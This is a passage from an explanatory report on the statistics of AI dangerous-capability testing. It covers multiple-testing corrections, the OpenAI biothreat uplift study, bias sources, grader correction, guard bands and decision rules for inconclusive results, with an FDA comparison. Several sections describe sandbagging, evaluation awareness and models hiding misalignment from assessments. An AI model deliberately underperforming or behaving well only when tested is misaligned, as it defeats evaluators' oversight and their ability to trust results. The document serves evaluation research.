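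Simes's test uses all the p-values instead of only the smallest. The tester sorts them from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with *k* × α ÷ *m*, where *m* is the number of tests. One p-value at or under its cutoff is enough to reject the null hypothesis. Suppose α is 5% and five alarm tests give p-values of 2%, 2.5%, 3.2%, 3.8% and 30%. The Bonferroni cutoff is 1% for every test, so there is no alarm. Simes's cutoffs are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and the fourth p-value is under its cutoff, so there is an alarm.

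Simes's test is better than Bonferroni's at detecting several moderately suspicious results. It keeps the error rate within the chosen limit if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways, whereas Bonferroni's always does. Simes's test doesn't show which capability caused an alarm. It can support an alarm about the model as a whole, or a claim that the model fails at some step of a chain, but it can't clear particular capabilities.

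Holm's procedure limits the chance of any false positive to the same level as plain Bonferroni and is at least as powerful. With *m* tests, the smallest p-value has to be at most α ÷ *m*, the next at most α ÷ (*m* − 1), and so on until one exceeds its limit. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before use, applies Holm's procedure to eight "gating" criteria. If a system has to pass all eight, the correction is unnecessary and only makes good systems harder to approve.

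### OpenAI's 2024 study of biological threats

The main result of OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) depended on a Bonferroni correction. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. The experts' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants did five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and OpenAI compared those with and without GPT-4 on five measures, including accuracy and completeness.

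GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students. OpenAI tested each measure on each task in both groups, and none of the 50 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. OpenAI doesn't state the corrected cutoff, but 5% divided by 50 is 0.1%. For a comparison of 25 people with 25 others to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the effect must be about 1.1 standard deviations at that cutoff, but only 0.7 at 5%. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only that.

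Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and that this needed no correction. He thought OpenAI had, probably by accident, done the reverse of hunting for significant results and underreported the risk. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes the correction as the main point of dispute over the study. He also notes that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who made one early error could score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

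The criticism of the Bonferroni correction is largely right. The correction makes false alarms rarer but misses more real effects, which favours the developer in a safety study. It also gives developers a reason to measure more outcomes, since each one makes the cutoff for evidence of danger stricter. OpenAI itself wrote that missed risks may be much worse than false alarms, and that many standard methods aim mainly to prevent false alarms.

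But accuracy was one of five measures in two groups, so a sceptic could still ask for a correction for ten comparisons. Marcus also picked out a result that needs such a correction. On the formulation task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, five high scorers would split at least this unevenly in its favour about 17% of the time. This was also only one of ten such comparisons.

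Dropping the correction would still not show which side of a safety threshold GPT-4 was on. Suppose the footnote refers to the experts and to a one-sided test at the 5% level. The lower confidence bound on their gain is then above zero. Because the interval is symmetric around the estimate of 0.88 points, the upper bound is below 2 × 0.88, or about 1.8 points. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", which is a claim about the upper bound. Judging whether 1.8 points is mild requires a threshold, but OpenAI wrote that nobody yet knew how large an increase would be dangerous.

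### What later trials did differently

Marcus had asked for a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test and no correction. Hong and colleagues studied novices, but they registered one main outcome, completing all three core laboratory tasks, and tested it at the 5% level. After registration, but before they knew which participants had used AI, they made some changes, such as lowering the amount of virus that counted as success.

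The study made no correction for testing four single tasks as secondary outcomes, on the grounds that each was a distinct skill and a correction would be "overly conservative". On cell culture, the AI group did better, with a p-value of 5.9% among all participants and 2.5% among those who attended nearly every session. A Bonferroni correction for four tasks would lower the cutoff to 1.25%, so neither result would pass. A tester mainly worried about missing a danger should still treat these results as a reason to test cell culture again.

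Relying on one main outcome is also risky, because a low success rate can leave the test with little power, as it did for Hong and colleagues. They afterwards pooled several tasks, as Zhang and colleagues also did, which makes a small but widespread benefit easier to detect. However, the FDA warns that a combined outcome can mislead when the effect is mainly on its least important part. In an uplift trial, an average over all stages could instead hide a large uplift at the one stage that stops most attackers.

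Guidance on such trials still conflicts. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends lenient corrections, reporting both raw and corrected p-values, and at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which is as strict as a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. Much of the conflict disappears once the claim is clear, because a strict level protects the developer when the claim is that a model gives uplift, and the public when the claim is that uplift is below a margin.

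### Many snapshots and the best of several scores

Developers often test several snapshots of a model during training. If ten snapshots are all exactly at the limit and the developer tests each on its own tasks at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The developer could then release that snapshot with a passing result. The developer can also argue that this snapshot really is less capable than the others, which someone who restarts a sequential test on the same model cannot. A second test on fresh tasks can check that argument, since it would wrongly pass the chosen snapshot at most 5% of the time.

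Requiring every snapshot to pass is more cautious and needs no correction. But if the developer then trains the model further, the tests don't cover the released version. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers are exploring automated measurements to check that later changes stay within acceptable bounds, but calls these techniques "not yet reliable".

Taking the highest score from several snapshots, as Anthropic does, tends to exaggerate capability, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually high partly by chance. If five snapshots each have a true success rate of 40% and attempt 100 tasks, the highest score averages about 46%.

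Testers have to try several prompts or sets of tools, because an attacker would, but reporting only the best result introduces the same bias. If eight setups each have a true success rate of 40%, and testers run each on a separate sample of 50 tasks, the best score will be 50% or more 56% of the time. To get an unbiased estimate, testers can choose the best setup on half of the tasks and report its score on the other half. If they claim only that the model is below the limit with every setup they tried, they can test each one at the 5% level without a correction, provided they publish all the results.

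## Errors that more trials do not reduce

The error rates so far account only for chance. Suppose a skilled attacker could get a model to solve 55% of the tasks in a dangerous class, but the testers' prompts and tools get it to solve only 40%. If the limit is 50%, a test with 20 tasks wrongly clears this model 13% of the time, rising to 62% with 100 tasks and nearly 100% with 1,000. More tasks make this error more likely because they narrow the confidence interval around 40% instead of 55%.

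Statisticians use the term "bias" for errors that more trials do not reduce. Bias that lowers a model's score makes a false clearance more likely, and bias that raises it makes a false alarm more likely.

| Source of bias | Usual effect on the score | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Retest some tasks with much more effort |
| Refusals | Too low | Count them and retest without safeguards |
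| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Train the model on similar tasks and see how fast it improves |
| Test items seen in training | Too high | Compare with new, unpublished items |
| Grader error | Either | Have experts regrade a sample |
| Unrealistic tasks | Either | Compare with a more realistic test |

### Scores that are too low

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to get a model's best performance. It can change results a great deal, as larger token budgets did in the simulated network attack. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) that developers' reports can leave it unclear whether a low score comes from the model's limits, weak elicitation or active safeguards.

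Refusals are easier to handle because testers can count them. If a model solves 30 of 100 tasks, fails 50 and refuses 20, its success rate is 30% with refusals counted as failures and 37.5% with refusals left out. The rate would be 50% if the model could have solved every task it refused. Leaving refusals out relies on the unchecked assumption that the refused tasks are about as hard for the model as the others. A cautious tester would use the 50% or, better, rerun the tasks on a version of the model without safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer who reports only results with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once users got around them.

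A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this selectively, it has to recognise when it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that this "evaluation awareness" may be more common than the company believes. One check is to train the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score rises much faster than that of a comparable model known to lack the skill, it probably had the skill already. Testers can try this check on a model they have trained to hide an ability.

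Repeating the test does little to protect against sandbagging. The expert campaign described earlier finds the harm in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If two such campaigns are independent and both find nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall 81-fold. But if one dangerous model in ten can hide its ability from every campaign, the odds fall only about sevenfold. A third campaign that finds nothing does not lower them further, because most of the dangerous models that pass twice would pass every time.

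### Familiar test items and unrealistic tasks

Models do better on questions whose answers were in their training data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 64 of the tasks in HCAST (about 34%), a set that METR uses to test AI agents, have public solutions. It is unclear how many of these are among the 97 tasks in METR's best-known benchmark. If a model solved 30% of new tasks and 60% of those with public solutions, it would score about 40% on a set with this mix.

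A model's score can be inflated if its training data included the test answers. In a test against a fixed threshold, this error is on the cautious side because it makes the model look more capable than it is. It can be dangerous in a comparison with an older model if only the older model has seen the answers, because the reference score is then too high. Testers can measure the effect by comparing scores on public and private items. Because the public items may be easier, it helps to include a model whose training ended before the solutions appeared.

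Unrealistic tasks can bias a result either way. A written test leaves out the manual skill that laboratory work requires, so it may exaggerate how much a model helps. A short test may understate it, because a real attacker may have months to work on a problem that a test participant sees for an afternoon. The best way to measure this bias is to give the same models both the less realistic test and a more realistic one. The closest published comparison is between the two novice trials described earlier, one at a computer and one in a laboratory. They used different people and tasks, so the difference between their results is at most a rough guide to the bias.

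Even a careful measure can be mistaken for a measure of something else. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a human. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors warns that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. For example, a time horizon isn't how long an AI can work independently, so a safety limit on independent work would need a different test or evidence of how the two are related.

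### Correcting for grader error

Grader error is the easiest of these biases to correct, because experts can check the grader's work. Two rates describe a grader. Its sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of real successes that it accepts, and its specificity, *Sp*, is the share of real failures that it rejects. If the model's true success rate is *p*, the share of answers that the grader accepts is

*q* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)

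The first term is real successes that the grader accepts, and the second is failures that it accepts by mistake. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *q* = *p* × (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + (1 − *Sp*), so

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose an automated grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and accepts 76 of a model's 200 answers, or 38%. The corrected rate is (0.38 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.33 ÷ 0.75, or 44%. The upper 95% bound on the accepted share is also 44%, and the same formula corrects it to 52%. If the limit is 50%, correcting the bound changes the model's result from a pass to a fail.

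This grader understates a model's success rate when the true rate is above 20% and overstates it when the true rate is lower. At very low rates, most apparent successes are wrong answers that the grader accepted. The grader would accept about 5% of answers from a model that never succeeded, so a test using uncorrected scores could hardly ever show that a model is below a 5% limit. When there are few apparent successes, the simplest solution is for experts to check each one.

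The correction depends on accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the 80% sensitivity was estimated from 100 correct answers, the true value could be as low as 72%, which would raise the bound on the model's success rate from 52% to 58%. The 58% bound can be wrong up to 10% of the time because it combines two 5% error rates. A grader may also be more lenient with one model's style of writing than another's, so testers should measure sensitivity and specificity on answers from the model they are testing. If the two add up to 100% or less, the grader is no better than guessing and no correction can help.

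### Guard bands

Laboratories that check products against legal limits have the same difficulty, since a measurement can be wrong for reasons that repeating it won't reveal. JCGM (2012), an international guide to measurement uncertainty, distinguishes a tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from an acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The gap between them is called the guard band. In one of the guide's examples, the tolerance limit for mercury in waste water is 10 nanograms per litre. If a laboratory accepted only readings of 8 or less, its guard band would be 2 nanograms per litre.

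A wider guard band lowers the chance of accepting a bad item, which the guide calls the consumer's risk, but raises the chance of rejecting a good one, the producer's risk. In safety testing, these errors are false clearances and false alarms. The guide treats the choice of both limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of error. Laboratories typically choose a guard band that keeps the risk of false acceptance below 2% or 5%, according to ISOBudgets' *Guard Banding*, written for calibration laboratories. A common method from ILAC-G8, the international accreditation bodies' guidance on decision rules, sets the guard band equal to the "expanded uncertainty", which is usually about two standard errors. *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, includes worked examples for a single upper limit, the form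 a safety threshold takes.

The pass mark of 5 out of 20 in the original invented test already leaves a gap of 25 points below the 50% limit, but that gap covers only sampling error. In the measurement guide, error includes systematic effects as well as random ones. For a safety test, this suggests a simple rule:

declare the model below the threshold only if upper confidence bound + allowance for bias < limit

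A model that solves 35 of 100 tasks has an upper 95% bound of about 44% on its success rate, so it passes against a limit of 50% if the testers count only sampling error. If they think better elicitation could raise the success rate by up to 10 points, they add 10 points to the bound, and the model fails at about 54%. To pass with this allowance, it could solve at most 31 tasks, compared with 41 without it. With 1,000 tasks and the same 35% score, the bound would be about 38%, and the model would pass even with the allowance. But a model that scored 42% would fail however many tasks the testers ran, because its score plus the allowance is already 52%.

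Adding a fixed number of points works badly for low limits, since a 10-point allowance makes clearance impossible when the limit is 10%. Multiplying the bound by a ratio is more sensible there. If better elicitation could raise the success rate by half, the bound has to be below 6.7%, which requires 44 tasks without a success instead of 29. However, multiplying may not be enough for a skill that appears only with better tools, since the rate could then jump from zero to almost any value.

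### Estimating the allowance

Laboratories can find an instrument's systematic error by measuring a reference standard of known value. AI testers seldom have a model whose full abilities they know, so they have to estimate the allowance for systematic error in other ways.

The most direct way to estimate how much ordinary testing understates a model's ability is to work much harder on a random subsample of tasks. Suppose specialists spend a week getting the most out of the model on 30 of the 100 tasks. The model had solved 10 of these, and now solves the same 10 plus 3 more. The gain is 10 percentage points, with an upper 95% bound of 24 points. Adding that to the original upper bound of 44% gives 68%. The testers would do better to use only the 30 intensive results, because 13 out of 30 gives a tighter upper bound of about 60%. Both bounds are too high to clear the model. An intensive subsample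 has to be fairly large to give a useful allowance for this error, and even then it covers only the methods that the specialists know about.

Developers can also learn from how much older models improved after release, by retesting each one with current tools and recording the gain. The time between the original test and the retest should match how long the new clearance has to last, because a one-year clearance has to allow for a year of improvement in tools. If gains for four earlier models were 4, 7, 9 and 12 points, a cautious tester who allows for a gain of 12 still has a one-in-five chance of allowing too little, assuming the new model is no different in kind from the other four. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 earlier models, and few developers have tested that many in a comparable way.

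If nobody can estimate the bias, the developer can still report how large it would have to be to change the verdict. For 35 successes out of 100, it would have to be a little over 6 points. Readers can then judge whether a hidden gap of that size is plausible. The developer also has to narrow the claim, for example to "below the limit with these tools and this budget", which is less than most safety policies require. Deliberate underperformance is the hardest case, because a model that can hide a skill completely could have a true rate anywhere up to 100%. An allowance large enough to cover that possibility would prevent any model from passing, so the developer would need evidence other than test scores.

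Outsiders can choose their own allowance only if they know how the developer ran the test. McCaslin and colleagues drew up STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It asks developers to disclose, among other things:

- the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing and the elicitation methods
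- the number of runs, the uncertainty in the scores and results under other testing conditions
- how the graders worked, how often human graders agreed, and whether anyone compared an automated grader with humans or with another grader
- which results would rule a capability in or out, what would falsify the conclusions, and whether the developer registered this beforehand
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements

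Developers can withhold details that might help an attacker if they show those details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that party's statement.

Results under other testing conditions are probably the most useful item for setting an allowance, because they show how far the score moves when the method changes. Agreement between graders is less useful than sensitivity and specificity would be, because if only 5% of answers are correct, a grader that rejects everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time. STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests, so a developer could comply fully by clearly describing a weak test.

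### How insensitive tests delay detection

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models what happens when evaluators use tests with limited sensitivity to track AI systems that keep improving. It places all dangers on a single scale of severity. Evaluators test at many points on the scale, and their estimate of a system's ability is the highest level that any test detects. In the model, a test for a level beyond the system's true ability always comes back negative, so the estimate is never too high and usually too low.

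How far it falls short depends on the sensitivity *r*, the rate of detection per unit of the scale. If *r* is the same everywhere, the estimate is too low by about 1/*r* on average, and the chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold is

1 − *e*<sup>−*r* × *d*</sup>

where *d* is how far past the threshold the model is. The chance is zero for a model exactly at the threshold. With a sensitivity of 2, it is 63% when the model is half a unit past the threshold, and it reaches 95% only at 1.5 units. If models advance by one unit a year, the evaluators would have to wait 18 months after the crossing to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

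Sensitivity can also vary along the scale. If the threshold is at 5 and no tests cover levels between 5 and 7, evaluators cannot detect the crossing until a model is past 7, however often they repeat the existing tests. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting investment between tests just above the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers, which limits how long a crossing can go unnoticed. They also warn that competition between AI companies may prevent the development of good tests or stop companies from acting on the results.

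The model shows why negative results from a set of tests may come from gaps in the set. It is less useful for calculating how much to allow for those gaps in a real evaluation, because nobody knows *r*, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to measure. It also leaves out errors that make an AI model look more capable than it is, such as familiar test items and lenient graders.

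### What finite tests can certify

Some of these problems would remain even if testers had unlimited skill. Wu and colleagues show that a developer can certify any model's average performance under specified conditions by sampling randomly from those conditions. But the result guarantees nothing about other conditions. To certify the average in each of ten settings that have nothing in common, a developer may need about ten times as many samples, and finding only the worst of the ten can take just as many. If the settings overlap, the developer can reweight one set of samples to cover several of them.

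A finite set of test results alone cannot show that a model never fails or never behaves dangerously, because the results also fit a second model that gives the same answers to every tested question and different answers elsewhere. To rule out the second model, testers need to know something that links tested cases to untested ones. Wu and colleagues give the example of a program known to compute some parity function, which reports whether an odd number of certain bits of its input are 1. Any wrong function of this type errs on exactly half of all possible inputs, so five random tests would catch it 97% of the time. They expect their negative results to extend to neural networks in general, and they advise evaluators to state what they assume about the tasks. Allowing 10 points for bias is one such assumption, namely that an attacker's success rate will be at most 10 points above the rate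 in the test.

Misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, is especially hard to rule out this way. A misaligned model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would be like the second model. In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affected their behaviour generally. It based the conclusion about misalignment partly on its alignment assessment, in which it looked for signs of misaligned behaviour, and partly on how it had trained the models and its experience with earlier ones.

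In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with the report about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because evaluation awareness might have weakened the assessment.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's October assessment of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public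 evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Still, their doubt about whether the methods would detect a higher risk concerns statistical power, and repeating the same assessments would not resolve it. Their main reason for thinking the risk is low also weakens as models become more capable, so later reports will have to rely more on alignment assessments and monitoring.

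## Setting rules in advance for inconclusive results

A developer with an inconclusive result still has to decide whether to release the model, and with which safeguards. If its policy has no rule for this case, people will choose how to interpret the result already knowing what they would lose by being cautious. A good rule depends on why the result is inconclusive.

### Too little data, or a model between the limits

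Suppose a model needs stronger safeguards if its success rate is above 80% but not if it is below 50%, as in Anthropic's virology tests. Two models both score 65%, the first with 13 successes in 20 trials and the second with 130 in 200.

The first model's 90% interval runs from about 44% to 82%. Its true rate could be below both limits, above both, or between them, so more trials may show which. The second model's interval runs from about 59% to 71%. Its rate is between the limits, and another thousand trials would only make the estimate more precise. Someone has to decide how to treat a model that succeeds about 65% of the time, since the answer can't be derived from the data.

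When a test is inconclusive because it had too few trials, running more will often show that the true success rate lies between the two thresholds. For example, suppose the thresholds are 50% and 80%, and a model succeeds in 13 of 20 trials. If all success rates were equally likely before the test, there is now a 9% chance that the true rate is below 50%, a 4% chance that it is above 80%, and an 86% chance that it is in between. A developer should therefore decide before running more trials what to do if the rate falls between the thresholds.

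An interval can lie in six positions against two limits:

| 90% interval | Example | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely below 50% | 5 of 20 (10% to 46%) | Below | No extra safeguards until the clearance expires |
| Crosses 50% only | 10 of 20 (30% to 70%) | Below or in the gap | Follow the rule for the gap; more trials could clear the model |
| Entirely between the limits | 130 of 200 (59% to 71%) | In the gap | Follow the rule for the gap; only a different test could change the verdict |
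| Crosses 80% only | 16 of 20 (60% to 93%) | In the gap or above | Full safeguards provisionally; more trials could relax them |
| Entirely above 80% | 20 of 20 (86% to 100%) | Above | Full safeguards |
| Crosses both limits | 13 of 20 (44% to 82%) | Undetermined | Full safeguards provisionally; more trials by a deadline |

In every row, the developer treats the model as the most dangerous kind that the data haven't ruled out. A policy with a single limit needs only three rows.

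Some methods don't allow for an inconclusive result. In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, the security company Irregular groups tasks by difficulty and assigns a model the difficulty at which its success rate falls to a preset figure, such as 10%. Irregular accepts that this loses information but thinks decisions often need one clear number. That number can depend heavily on luck. If a model's true success rate at some difficulty is exactly 10%, it will still score below 10% in 39% of 20-trial tests. Publishing an interval for the level would take little extra work and would show when the model might belong one level higher.

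### What the developer can do

A developer can respond to a wide interval by running more trials of the same kind, but has to limit the number of attempts in advance. With a single limit of 50%, a pass mark of 5 out of 20 wrongly clears a model at the limit 2.1% of the time. The developer could use that pass mark on two separate sets of tasks and keep the total error rate below 5%, but not on three. E-values offer more freedom because, as Koobs and Koning note, a tester can multiply the e-values of independent rounds. For example, e-values of 8 and 3 multiply to 24, which is above the 20 needed for a 5% error rate.

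A harder or independent test is better than more trials when the model is clearly in the gap, or when testers suspect a bias that repeated trials would share. For example, a model that completes 65% of written virology tasks might fail almost every time when it has to guide a novice in a laboratory. The developer should name the second test and its pass mark beforehand.

Provisional safeguards let a developer release the model while testing continues. If the model turns out to be below the threshold, users will have faced some needless refusals and the developer will have paid for extra security.

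The developer can also apply only some of the safeguards. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a model is above the threshold, and a false clearance would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the full set of safeguards has an expected loss of 0.97 and prevents an expected loss of only 0.60. But if one safeguard accounts for a fifth of the loss from a false alarm and prevents 60% of the harm from a false clearance, it has an expected loss of 0.19 and prevents 0.36, so the developer should apply it by itself. Protecting the model's weights from theft is a natural candidate, since nobody can undo a theft.

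Of the options, delay burdens honest users the most. It makes the most sense when a release can't be undone, such as when a company publishes a model's weights.

### Acting on a probability

The choice of whether to apply safeguards can follow directly from the losses that the two errors would cause. Let *P* be the probability that the model is above the threshold, C<sub>alarm</sub> the loss from a false alarm, and C<sub>clearance</sub> the loss from a false clearance.

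- With safeguards, the expected cost of error is (1 − *P*) × C<sub>alarm</sub>.
- Without them, it is *P* × C<sub>clearance</sub>.

Safeguards are the cheaper choice when the second figure is larger than the first, which happens when

*P* > C<sub>alarm</sub> ÷ (C<sub>alarm</sub> + C<sub>clearance</sub>)

If a false clearance costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%.

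This *P* differs from the p-value, which was 5.8% for the original invented model with 6 successes in 20 and a limit of 50%. *P* also depends on how likely each success rate was before the test. If all were equally likely, *P* is 3.9%. That is just under the cutoff, so the safeguards would not apply to the model, even though it would not have passed the exact test at the 5% level.

A different starting belief or cost ratio can reverse that decision. In this table, the starting chance varies, but the rates on each side of the limit remain equally likely:

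| Chance of being above the limit before the test | After 6 of 20 | False clearance costs 5 times as much (cutoff 16.7%) | 20 times (4.8%) | 100 times (1.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | No safeguards | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| 50% | 3.9% | No safeguards | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 80% | 14% | No safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| 90% | 27% | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |

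The result also depends on the shape of the starting belief. A tester who was sure beforehand that the true rate lay between 40% and 60%, with even odds on each side of the limit, would end at 18% instead of 3.9%. Treating all rates as equally likely isn't neutral either. With a limit of 10%, it means starting with a 90% chance that the model is above the limit.

The cost ratio depends on whether the developer can reverse the decision. Suppose a decision will stand for one month, until the next test. For a model on the company's own servers, either error lasts a month, and the ratio stays at 20. If the company wants to publish the weights, a false alarm still delays release by only a month, but a false clearance lasts as long as people use the model. If that is two years, the ratio rises to 480 and the cutoff falls to about 0.2%. The model with a 3.9% chance of being above the limit could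 therefore go on the company's servers without extra safeguards, but its weights should stay private for the month.

The cost rule works better alongside confidence bounds than in place of them. The bounds can be used to classify a result as "below" or "above", and the cost rule to choose what to do in the meantime about a result that is neither. A developer might want to use only the cost rule because it always gives an answer, but a developer who expects its model to be safe can then clear it on very little data. A confidence bound limits false clearances whatever anyone believed beforehand. Someone other than the developer should set the costs and the starting probability before the test. Jackson and colleagues propose estimating cyber risk with Bayesian networks, which link probabilities so that new evidence about one updates the others. Such a network could supply *P*, although some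 of its inputs would also be guesses.

*P* adds little when a model is known to be in the gap, because the remaining disagreement is about how much harm a model with a 65% success rate would do. If harm rises steadily as the success rate goes from 50% to 80%, safeguards that grow stricter over that range make more sense than one rule for the whole gap.

### Whether another round of testing is worth the money

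The same losses can be used to calculate how much a further test is worth. In the earlier example, the model succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts, all success rates were considered equally likely beforehand, and wrongly leaving the safeguards off was 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm has a loss of 1, leaving the safeguards off has an expected loss of 0.039 × 20, or 0.78, where 0.039 is the probability that the model is above the threshold. Applying them has an expected loss of 0.96.

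Now suppose the developer can run another 20 tasks. It would still leave the safeguards off after 8 or fewer successes in this second round, but would apply them after 9 or more, which has a 22% chance of happening. The second round lowers the expected cost from 0.78 to 0.31 times the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $1 million, the developer should be willing to pay up to about $470,000 for the second round, including the cost of any delay.

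No test can be worth more than the expected cost of deciding now, because even perfect knowledge could only reduce that cost to zero. If the model had solved 2 of 20, the expected cost would be about $2,200, and more testing would be a waste of money.

A test is also useless for this decision if no result would change what the developer does. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is above the threshold, and an independent red team would find the harm in 80% of models above it and 10% of models below it. If the red team finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9%. That is still over the cutoff of 4.8%, so the developer would apply safeguards either way. For finding nothing to change the decision, the red team would have to find the harm in about 90% of models above the threshold.

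These calculations do not account for bias. If weak elicitation lowered the first score, a second round with the same tools would be less informative than calculated.

### The FDA's two limits for diabetes drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote a rule of this kind in 2008. A year earlier, an analysis of more than 40 small trials had linked rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, to a 43% increase in heart attacks, with an interval from 3% to 98%. Companies' trials were too small to detect such a risk. FDA (2018) counted 40, 38 and 18 cardiovascular events in the original trials of three drugs from that period. Even if those events had split evenly between equal groups, the 95% intervals for the risk ratios would have extended up to about 1.9, 1.9 and 2.5.

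FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set two limits. Each applied to the upper end of the 95% interval for the ratio of cardiovascular events with the drug to events without it:

- At 1.8 or above, the company needed more data before it applied for approval.
- Between 1.3 and 1.8, FDA could approve the drug if its benefits justified the risks, but would generally require a further trial to bring the bound below 1.3.
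- Below 1.3, the company generally needed no further trial.

Two limits made sense because the second was so much more expensive to meet. With equal groups, the number of events needed is approximately

events ≈ 4 × (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² ÷ (ln *M*)²

where *M* is the limit. For a 2.5% error rate, 90% power and a drug with no effect, ruling out 1.8 takes 122 events, which was the minimum in the trial of semaglutide that its maker ran before approval. Ruling out 1.3 takes about 611.

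The rule depended mainly on the upper bound, so it put two different situations in the same category. An interval from 0.7 to 1.7 means the trial was small. One from 1.35 to 1.7 means the drug probably raises the risk by more than 30%, and a further trial would probably never bring the upper bound below 1.3. The FDA partly addressed this by warning that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper bound under 1.8.

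Companies spent a lot to comply. *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight* (Regier, Venkat and Close, 2016) reports that every novel diabetes drug approved under the rule had its own cardiovascular trial, typically with 5,000 to 15,000 people over a planned three to five years. *New Antihyperglycemic Drugs and Heart Failure* puts total enrolment since 2008 at more than 160,000. One large company, Bristol-Myers Squibb, left the field. Alexander Fleming, a former FDA regulator quoted in AJMC's *Cardiovascular Outcomes Trials Now a Mainstay of ADA Sessions*, said the trials added three to four years to the review process.

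Approving drugs partway through a trial could also spoil the rest of the trial, because the early results would be published. Sanofi withdrew an application in 2013 to avoid that risk. Two of the ten experts whom Regier and colleagues interviewed called the system a "problematic compromise" and said that companies would ideally finish the trial before approval.

None of the trials found an increased risk of heart attacks or strokes, and some found a benefit. The saxagliptin trial found more hospital admissions for heart failure, which the rule's main measure did not cover. The alarm about rosiglitazone may have been false. FDA restricted the drug in 2010, then lifted the restrictions on prescribing in 2013 after a new analysis of a large trial. Turner (2020), in *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety*, thinks it reasonable to infer that FDA no longer believed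 the 2007 analysis.

When FDA reviewed the rule in 2018, eight trials had finished without finding excess risk, but that doesn't show the rule was unnecessary. If those eight drugs were a random sample of new diabetes drugs, up to 31% of new diabetes drugs could still be harmful, by the formula for a model that never succeeds. The advisory panel voted only 10 to 9 to keep the requirement, according to AJMC's *After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials*.

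FDA's draft *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew both limits. It instead sets minimums for testing each drug, including 4,000 patient-years of exposure in late-stage trials and at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease. A company may still have to rule out a particular level of risk, but only if there is a specific safety concern. Sharma, Pagidipati and colleagues recommended keeping only the 1.3 limit and requiring drugs to meet it before approval. Either change would eliminate the middle category.

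The FDA could relax its rule because each clean trial made harm from the next drug seem less likely. That reasoning is weaker for AI models. If eight models have been below a threshold and the ninth is more capable than all of them, their results are little evidence that the ninth is below it too.

### Deadlines and expiry dates

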